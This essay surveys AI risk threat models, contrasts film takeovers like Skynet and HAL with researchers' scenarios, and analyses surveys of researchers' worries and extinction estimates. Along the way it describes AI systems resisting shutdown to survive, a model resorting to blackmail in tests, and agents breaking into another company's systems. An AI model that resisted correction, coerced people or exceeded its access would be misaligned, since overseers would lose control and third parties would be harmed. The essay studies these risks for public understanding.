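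People could also keep their influence without working, by owning shares and voting. Shares would help those who have them, but many people own few or none. Ownership also gives people less influence if they cannot tell what the company is doing. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world when it is not. Votes might similarly lose influence if politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

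Kulveit and colleagues also argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. But retired people keep their votes and often win larger pensions, even though they pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army. So political rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least for a minority whose children and neighbours still work. Nobody knows whether those rights would last if almost everyone were in the same position.

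A more hopeful objection is that aligned AI could defend people's interests. Every citizen might have an AI adviser as capable as any company's, able to read a thousand-page law overnight and explain whom it would hurt. This would help a great deal with problems that come from ignorance, but less with the haulage company's problem. Its manager may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to keep human approval unless her rivals accept the same rule. AI advisers could help negotiate one, but a company or country that expected to win the race would have reason to refuse.

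Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat the public as passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries would also respond differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. The European Union, with its strong worker protections, might absorb job losses better than the United States.

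Kulveit and colleagues expect people to attempt resistance, but think that economic and political pressures would gradually weaken these attempts and that AI-assisted policing could prevent revolts. Their view has some historical support, since the workers who broke looms did not stop their adoption.

Jedlička's objection is a stronger argument against a smooth decline than for feeling safe. He thinks AI could divide societies into people who live off it and people who have lost their work to it, and that the two groups might come into serious conflict. The expectation of very advanced AI could start such a conflict before the technology arrives.

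Resistance would also require people to notice the problem, and the usual statistics would not help much. Labour's share of income could fall to 10% both in a country whose citizens lived comfortably on dividends and in one where AI systems made nearly all the spending decisions. To tell these cases apart, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

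## How film takeovers differ from researchers' scenarios

A slow loss of influence that barely shows in economic statistics would be hard to turn into a good action film. The table below compares the typical film takeover with the four families of threat.

| Feature | Film takeover | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine wants to survive or rule, and is hostile to people | A goal the developers did not intend | An attacker's greed, ideology or hatred | Profit or power for owners or officials | Convenience and competition |
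| Consciousness | The machine wakes up | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Physical form | Robots, often humanoid | Software, which may operate machines or direct people | Software, or a weapon it helped to make | Software, perhaps with drones | Everyday software |
| Speed | Turns in a moment, then fights for years | Disputed | Hours for a cyberattack, much longer for a biological weapon | Days for a coup, years for a slow entrenchment | Years or decades |
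| Visibility | Open war | Possibly hidden until late | Hidden preparation, usually visible damage | A secret plot, or steps that look ordinary | Low |
| Part played by people | Victims and heroes | They build the system and hand it tasks | They attack and defend | A few benefit and others lose leverage | Nearly everyone takes part |
| Chance of resistance | Good | Good early, disputed later | Good against most attacks | Good while workers and officials can refuse | Uncertain, with no enemy to defeat |
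| Ending | People win, or fight on | Anything from a repaired fault to extinction | Usually limited damage, at worst mass death | Lasting rule by a few | Hardship, or a permanent loss of influence |

### Hatred, bodies and a war people can win

None of the researchers' threat models requires a machine that hates people. In misuse scenarios, the people using the AI may hate their victims. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. An AI system could help such a group without having any feelings about the victims.

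Loss-of-control scenarios usually assume that the AI is indifferent to people. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Carlini's essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* describes one way this could happen, in which very advanced systems need so much energy that they divert energy that people use to produce food.

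An AI could still come to hate people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that models absorb humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that one might turn out paranoid or violent. A model might also decide that people deserve extinction because they eat animals. If Anthropic is right that internet text about evil AI led Claude to resort to blackmail in tests, films could conceivably contribute to the hostility they depict.

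Consciousness matters little even to the plot of the Terminator films. Skynet becomes self-aware on August 29, 1997, but the war could start the same way if Skynet had only learned to predict that people would switch it off. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has a goal in the sense that matters to the person it is chasing, whether or not it feels anything.

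According to the same page, a misaligned superhuman system would need only an internet connection, because it could pay or manipulate people to do its physical work. Amodei adds that people already do tasks for others they have never met, and that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars. A takeover may still involve force. Paul Christiano, whose *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence, later explained that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant. The films are wrong to suggest that the danger depends on walking metal skeletons, but some research scenarios could include an AI-controlled army.

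The long war in films is harder to defend, because it requires the two sides to stay evenly matched. If they started out equal and the machines' strength doubled every year while the humans' stayed the same, the machines would be eight times as strong after three years. A system that could improve itself would probably win quickly or lose before it became strong enough to fight a war.

Researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely. A Lawfare review of Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) lists as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Extinction is especially hard to argue for. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival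 and adaptation would all fail. An ending like gradual disempowerment, which people could survive, also doesn't suit a war film.

### What the Terminator films get right

The first two Terminator films give different reasons for Skynet's attack, and each resembles part of the argument about loss of control. In *The Terminator*, the defence system decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), Matthew Yglesias interprets this as the system applying an instruction to eliminate threats too broadly. On that reading, Skynet has the same fault as the boat that circled its targets.

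In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to disconnect it. It then fires missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. This resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek things like survival because they help with almost any goal. But the dialogue mentions no task that Skynet wants to finish, so it may simply want to live. HAL in *2001* is a better illustration because it has a mission to protect.

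The films are also right that people might voluntarily hand over dangerous powers to machines. In *Terminator 2*, the US military converts its stealth bombers to fly without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, so the government funds Skynet and removes human decisions from strategic defence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a similar story in which no machine rebels. Generals ask AI systems for advice and find it better than their own judgement. A new weapon shortens the time to respond to an attack, so they reluctantly let the systems retaliate without human approval, and their rivals do the same. One system reports an attack that never happened and strikes back. The rivals' systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

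The generals in this scenario know the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. A leader who regards defeat as no better than extinction would readily take that risk, though it is a terrible one for people in other countries, who would have survived the defeat.

A person has stopped such a chain of events in real life. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An automated system might have made the same judgement, but if it had not, nobody would have been there to overrule it.

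### What the usual plot leaves out

*Terminator 2* includes an owner, Cyberdyne, which becomes the largest supplier of military computers, but the company no longer matters once Skynet attacks. A thought experiment in Amodei's essay includes dangers that the film leaves out. He imagines that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country. They might be hostile, as in the films, but they might also work as mercenaries for terrorists, serve a dictator, or compete peacefully and put everyone else out of work. They could be equally intelligent in each case, so an audience can't tell which danger a machine poses from its intelligence alone.

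Owners can also add to the danger without wanting power over anyone, unlike the usual film villain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI companies to Ford, which designed the Pinto in only 25 months to compete with imported cars and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. As Microsoft prepared to compete in AI, an executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

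Film takeovers also leave out ordinary users. In another story by Hendrycks and colleagues, people start by letting AI draft their emails and end up with an economy that moves too fast for them to follow. Skynet has to fight the people who want to disconnect it, but in this story many people would oppose disconnection because they depend on the systems, have invested in them, or believe that AI deserves rights.

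Even an operator willing to switch a system off may not be able to stop the harm. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, switching a system off works if people notice the danger in time, can find every part of the process, and can stop it without causing something worse. These conditions may well hold for a model on one company's computers. If copies at several companies also helped to run hospitals and power grids, finding them all would be harder and stopping them could cost lives.

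Slow change would also give an audience no single moment when the machine turns. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order and finding that nobody carries it out, a takeover without a battle. But he expects events to look more like the popular caricature if AI improves very fast, because the crucial steps would then happen inside one laboratory instead of across society. Researchers have not settled how fast AI will improve, so it is unclear how much the films mislead about the speed of a takeover.

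### *WALL-E* and other films about AI

Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) shows a danger much closer to social disruption. Its human characters live on a spaceship where robots do all the work. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) describes them, after almost 700 years of this, sitting in moving chairs with screens in front of them, hardly talking to one another or noticing where they are.

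*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the film *WALL-E* to illustrate "enfeeblement", in which people delegate so much to machines that they lose the knowledge to govern themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, also used this example. Its 2023 overview says that enfeeblement would probably come from "a gradual slide into dependence" and not from a violent coup. The example reached a wide audience that year, when the center organised a public warning about extinction and the BBC reported that the center's list of threats included the film's plot.

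Stuart Russell similarly warns that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", as quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026). He worries that they would lose the skills needed to maintain their civilisation. The paper argues that losing meaningful involvement with the world and each other would be worse. *WALL-E* shows both losses, since its passengers can barely stand and have stopped paying attention to their neighbours.

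*WALL-E* is less convincing about recovery. The ship's autopilot follows an old order never to return to Earth and confines the captain to his quarters. He struggles to his feet, switches it off by hand and takes everyone home to start farming. People whose families had not farmed for centuries would probably find this much harder than the film suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also cites *WALL-E*, warns that people who rely on AI for decisions may lose the ability to recognise bad advice. A captain who had lost that ability might never have questioned the autopilot.

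Other films illustrate narrower problems. In *Minority Report* (2002), the police accuse an officer of a future murder because a system they trust predicts that he will commit it. The predictions come from psychics rather than a computer, but Stephanie Hare told the BBC that the same problem arises when an opaque AI system refuses someone a mortgage or parole. She also uses *The Matrix* to start conversations with clients about faked videos and elections, topics that relate to the film's simulated world and not to its war against the machines.

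### The dispute over the Terminator comparison

Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons to *The Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast, Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the film's threat was real. She said AI risk did not look much like the film. She added that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work because people found the stories ridiculous. In 2018, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The Future of Life Institute says such articles combine three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

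A writer called skluug replied to Piper in a 2022 forum essay, *AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*. The essay reduces both the film and the real concern to the claims that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Yglesias then adopted the argument and added that the relevant character is Skynet, not the android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

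On motive, skluug's argument is stronger than Piper's. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and the speech in which a machine calls humanity a plague comes from *The Matrix*. Piper's objection applies more to the takeover people remember than to the one in the script. The objection to robots is also weaker against Skynet, which does most of its killing with nuclear missiles.

The critics are right that the war in Terminator is unrealistic, but that is little reassurance. As skluug points out, the film leaves out superintelligence because humans would have no chance against it and there would be no story. If that is the main inaccuracy, the real danger could be "worse than Terminator".

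The comparison fails for the other three families of threat. An AI that helps a terrorist or runs a dictator's surveillance is dangerous because it does what its user wants, so the claim that AI may not share people's goals doesn't describe the danger. The essay says that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views together represent the field fairly well, but that is true only of researchers concerned with loss of control. Even for loss of control, the two claims do not explain why training would produce the wrong goals or why people would fail to correct them.

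In Scientific American, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun object instead that worrying about the Terminator distracts people from weapons, lost jobs and inequality. The table partly supports them, since someone who knew only the film would not think of most of these dangers, though a film that omits them can still be right about another.

Yglesias also credits the films with showing why the problem is political. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research behind Skynet, and in the third film the military builds it anyway. He concludes that sabotage would fail and that an American ban would give China the lead, so people have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe. The films support his point about sabotage better than his point about a ban, because none of them shows rival states trying to agree on limits. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could track advanced chips much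 as they track uranium, which would make such an agreement easier to enforce.

Comparing plots cannot settle the remaining concern, which is fear of ridicule. skluug thinks denying the comparison makes this worse, because a speaker who then describes machines killing everyone will seem confused or evasive. Yglesias suggests answering the comparison with "Basically!" and then explaining that the worry is about Skynet's decision, not androids with shotguns. This is more accurate than a plain yes or no, provided the speaker is talking about loss of control.

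People tend to think that the message they already believe is also the one that works. A 2025 book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a similar split between cautious campaigners and MIRI, in which each side sincerely holds its position and also thinks it is better publicity. Amodei blames "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" for part of the backlash against AI safety after 2023. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, rejects this and blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Amodei still borrows from science fiction himself, titling his section on loss of control "I'm sorry, Dave", which HAL says to the astronaut it has locked out of the ship.

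## What researchers name as their greatest worry

Few AI researchers name anything like HAL or Skynet as their main worry. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One respondent dismissed both machines by name and worried instead about people deploying AI far more "stupid" than either for their own benefit. Another complained that the public treats AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

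The 3% figure for existential risk comes from a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues ran between June 20 and July 22, 2024. They published their analysis of 4,260 responses in March 2026. The open-ended question drew 3,718 written answers. Respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Smaller shares named hype (5.1%), alignment and control (4.0%), concentration of power (3.9%) and existential risk (3.4%, or about 126 people).

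The team chose an open question partly because they think surveys asking for the odds of extinction hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. An open question also avoids suggesting answers. When the same researchers picked harms from a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three. In answer to the open question, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned the data used to train AI.

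### How the categories change the result

The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the main coder explains that the team tried software first, then sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped them, and writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

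Adding up related categories gives a fuller picture but risks counting people twice, because coders could assign up to three categories to each answer even though the question asked for one thing. The published shares total about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 categories. Someone who feared that nobody could control a rogue AI before it wiped out humanity might count under both "existential risk" and "alignment and control".

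The table therefore gives a range for each threat. The lower figure is the total if everyone in the smaller categories is also in the largest one, and the higher figure is the total if nobody is in more than one category.

| Threat | Categories included | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, narrowly defined | Alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%) | 4.0% | 7.4% |
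| Loss of control, broadly defined | The same two, plus advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Corporate power | Power concentration (3.9%), profit-driven development (3.2%), technology companies (2.1%) | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use (10.6%), manipulation (1.9%), fraud (0.9%) | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Social disruption | Misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%), general societal impacts (5.2%), deskilling (2.3%) | 8.8% | 23.4% |

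The true figures are probably nearer the high end. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate figures for those four categories add up to 26.8%, so double counting added only about two points. The overlap could be larger for existential risk and alignment, which are more closely related.

On this reading, loss of control worried two to four times as many researchers as the headline suggests, and about as many as corporate power did. The main finding still holds, because even under the broadest definition 88% of answers were about something else. That definition is also generous. One answer filed under "advanced AI" reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which may not be a worry.

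The figure for deliberate misuse is even less certain, because it leaves out the 9.9% of respondents whom the coders put under "misuse". The coders defined that category as incorrect or inappropriate use, which sounds like carelessness, but their example of a respondent who feared a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" sounds deliberate. Karanam notes that few respondents said who would misuse AI or how. If everyone in the "misuse" category meant deliberate harm, the total could reach 23.3%.

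Some answers also fit more than one family of threat. The answer that dismissed HAL and Skynet counts under malicious use, but its bad actors include armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations", which are closer to concentration of power. The misinformation example, fake videos made to influence voters, is misuse as much as social disruption.

### Who answered the UCL survey

The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who wrote AI papers posted online since 2020. Of those invited, 7.6% started the survey and 3,718 (3.7%) answered the open question. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Nobody knows which way this skews the results. Researchers who fear extinction might be keen to reply, but so might those who are tired of hearing about it.

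About 77% of respondents worked in universities or other research organisations. That probably doesn't explain the low figure for existential risk, because Karanam found a similar figure among researchers in industry. But "industry" here includes any firm whose staff publish AI research. The results do not separate out the few companies that build the most advanced models, where researchers such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger have voiced the greatest alarm.

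Beliefs about where AI is heading made more difference. About 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

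O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But half the sample thought AGI was inevitable, which fits poorly with that conclusion. The survey did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had in mind something well short of superintelligence. Others may expect superintelligence but worry more about what criminals will do with AI in the meantime.

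The survey's greatest weakness today is its age. Hype, public misunderstanding of AI and poor performance together made up as much as 14.5% of answers, and many of these respondents worried that people thought AI was more capable than it was. One wanted people to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Two years later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems and organising themselves on a message board. Some of those respondents would probably answer differently now, but only a repeat of the survey could show how many, or whether they would switch to loss of control or to something like jobs.

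### A panel of risk specialists

For the Queensland survey, which researchers at MIT helped to run, Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries who work on AI's dangers for a living. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and about 79% of the experts completed all three. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026.

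The experts considered 24 risks. One question asked all of them to choose the three that most concerned them over the next five years:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning the loss of shared facts (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

The experts agree less than a ranking suggests. Almost three-quarters of them left the leading risk out of their three choices. It was chosen about twice as often as it would have been if everyone had picked at random, when each risk would have received 12.5%.

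The survey format explains much of why this expert panel named power centralization six times as often as the UCL sample, where it came to 3.9%. Panel members chose three of 24 risks, while UCL respondents gave one open answer that could fall into any of 50 categories, so each risk on the panel's list drew far more votes. Concentration of power was named 1.9 times as often as the average risk in the panel and 1.4 times as often as the average category in the UCL sample, which received about 2.7%. This correction is rough, because some categories are broader than others, but it reduces the sixfold gap to a modest one.

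The experts also estimated how bad each risk could get by 2030. For every risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert on cyberattacks might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. The published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points given to catastrophic harm. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

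| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With safeguards, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The order within the table means little, because the uncertainty range for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, includes the central estimate for every other risk listed. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another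 a few voluntary tests.

A loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, the top level, so these percentages are not the odds of mass death. Suppose an expert on cyberattacks sees a 20% chance of hacking that costs 100 billion dollars but kills nobody, and a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people. She would put about 21% on catastrophe. So would a colleague who was nearly certain that losses from cyberattacks would stay small but feared a 21% chance of a man-made plague, and the average does not show which of these views the experts held.

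The financial threshold was originally 10 billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial run, because cybercrime and similar harms already cost more than that in a year. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on money because it was easy to quantify.

With pragmatic safeguards, environmental harm still had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the figure for misalignment fell to 9%. The low threshold for catastrophe helps to explain this odd result, because 100 billion dollars of damage is easier to imagine from years of energy use than from a single misaligned system. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and most of the 125 who rated misalignment were presumably different people, so the figures don't show that specialists fear environmental harm more.

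Vasco Grilo raised another difficulty in a comment on the forum post where Slattery (2026) announced the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of harm instead of AI alone. If they would change little, the experts may have counted disasters that would happen anyway, since nearly everything now involves some AI. The study has no estimate for a world without AI, so its results do not settle the question.

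The choice of experts probably raises the numbers. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only the dangers they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often consider extreme outcomes more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside those companies.

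### Europeans on democracy, Americans on security

Concentration of power was selected by a larger share of the European expert panel surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues than of any other group surveyed, at 55% (12 of 22 people). A single changed vote would have moved that figure by more than four points.

The question also made this answer more likely. Respondents were asked which risks were most prominent for democratic societies and could choose up to three from a list of eight. Disinformation came second with ten votes, discrimination came third with nine, and the safety and security of advanced AI systems received five. Extinction was not on the list, though several respondents volunteered that they were more concerned about nearer dangers.

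The gap almost disappeared when the same panel ranked seven emerging issues by importance, in a question that did not mention democracy. Concentration of power averaged 3.52 and the misalignment and safety of advanced models averaged 3.76 (lower means more important). With about 21 people answering, that difference is too small to matter.

As a group that writes and studies rules for foreign companies, the panel also had good reason to think about corporate power. Its first round consisted of eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. They answered in April and May 2024, when the EU was completing its AI Act and most of the dominant AI companies were American.

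American national security professionals worry more about enemies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 of them, 72% put adversarial misuse among the top three threats to US national security, ahead of automated disinformation. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department and about a fifth for the intelligence agencies. Their careers have trained them to consider who might attack the country and how, and the survey question was about threats of that kind.

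Many of the same respondents took loss of control seriously, which the ranking alone does not show. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported and partnered in the survey, and this may have influenced who took part and what they were asked. But the timing, if anything, lowered the figures, because the survey closed on July 15, 2026, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

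### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is the most lopsided result among the studies, but its sample is one of the smallest.

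The researchers worried about automated AI research mainly because it makes other dangers arrive sooner. In 18 interviews, they described it as a risk that amplifies the rest, and one said it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17, they feared that laws and human understanding would fall behind. Six mentioned concentration of power, since the first company to automate its research might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. A researcher could therefore name automated research as the most urgent risk and still think the eventual harm would come from criminals or a dictator.

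The figure of 20 out of 25 describes the study's participants, not AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team also sought out sceptics, but a sceptic who has written a paper about intelligence explosions still takes the idea more seriously than someone who never thinks about it. Of 182 people invited, 157 did not take part.

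The earlier conversation may also have influenced participants' answers. They had already discussed how AI might speed up its own development, and whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this produces superintelligence within a year. The interviewer then asked how much the prospect worried them compared with other AI risks. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for their charts, and a single researcher developed the themes, with no second reader to catch doubtful judgements.

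The interviews help explain why researchers disagree. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their managers encouraged discussion of it. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen progress more closely. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. All of these explanations could be true, so it is hard to tell whether company researchers came to see the danger through their work or already believed in it when they joined.

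None of the UCL survey's categories is about AI doing AI research. The closest is the speed of development, at 1.6%. Automated research may have seemed remote to most of the field in mid-2024, or it may still mainly worry people who work on it or near it. The interviews took place a year later with people chosen for their interest in the subject, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

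## What probability researchers give to catastrophe

Researchers who don't name extinction as their greatest worry may still think it possible, so a survey has to ask them how likely they think it is. People in the field often call this probability "p(doom)". The best-known survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It offered them $50 each, and about 15% replied.

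### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent answered one of three similar questions, assigned at random. All three were about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning that people lose control of their future for good.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
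| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost the same as in the first row. Four of these ten gave at least 10%, as did between 41% and 51% of respondents in the real survey, depending on the question. The headline "researchers think there is a 5% chance" therefore describes the middle of a very wide range, not a figure most of them agree on.

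The median probability in the second row is twice that in the first, although it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction. People might also use it to build a weapon, for example. The 2022 round of the survey had the same pattern. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

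Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% among long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, an average of 9%. This is well below the averages in the table, even though the assumption should have raised it. The figure may be lower because respondents also had to assign probability to good outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%.

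Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such a large effect, but their survey didn't test this.

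### Concern about eleven scenarios

A separate question asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
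- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worse economic inequality (71%)

Respondents could rate any number of scenarios as extremely concerning, which is a large part of why false information got 86% here, when only 8.8% of the researchers in the UCL survey named misinformation as their one greatest worry. Grace and colleagues also point out that a high rating may mean the respondent thinks a scenario is likely, disastrous, or both.

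In their other answers, these researchers accepted some parts of the argument about loss of control more than others. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, as the boat did when it circled its targets. Seeking power was the only one of the eleven listed traits that the typical respondent gave a less than even chance. Just over half called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now.

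### Criticism of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. The second objection is fair for the question on long-run outcomes, but the three extinction questions made no such assumption, and their averages were higher.

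Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. In threat model terms, the question gives the damage but omits the source, the means and the steps. One respondent's 5% may refer to an engineered virus and another's to a machine takeover, which call for different safeguards. The question about inability to control AI is more specific, but it also leaves out what the systems would do. The survey is therefore a poor guide to which precautions to take, though these omissions matter less if the aim is only to learn whether researchers dismiss the danger.

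Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, criticised the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its effort into existential risk from AI. The movement provides some of AI Impacts' funding. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that the team has little reason to please its backers because funding for this work has been easy to find.

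A more serious possibility is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if those who dropped out or skipped questions were the least worried, the true median would still be 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", so campaigners cannot have produced the figure.

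That result also gives a reason to doubt the figure, though. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may be little more than a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, but argues that they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also argues that governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate. The survey supports her first point, as long as readers don't treat 5% as a measurement.

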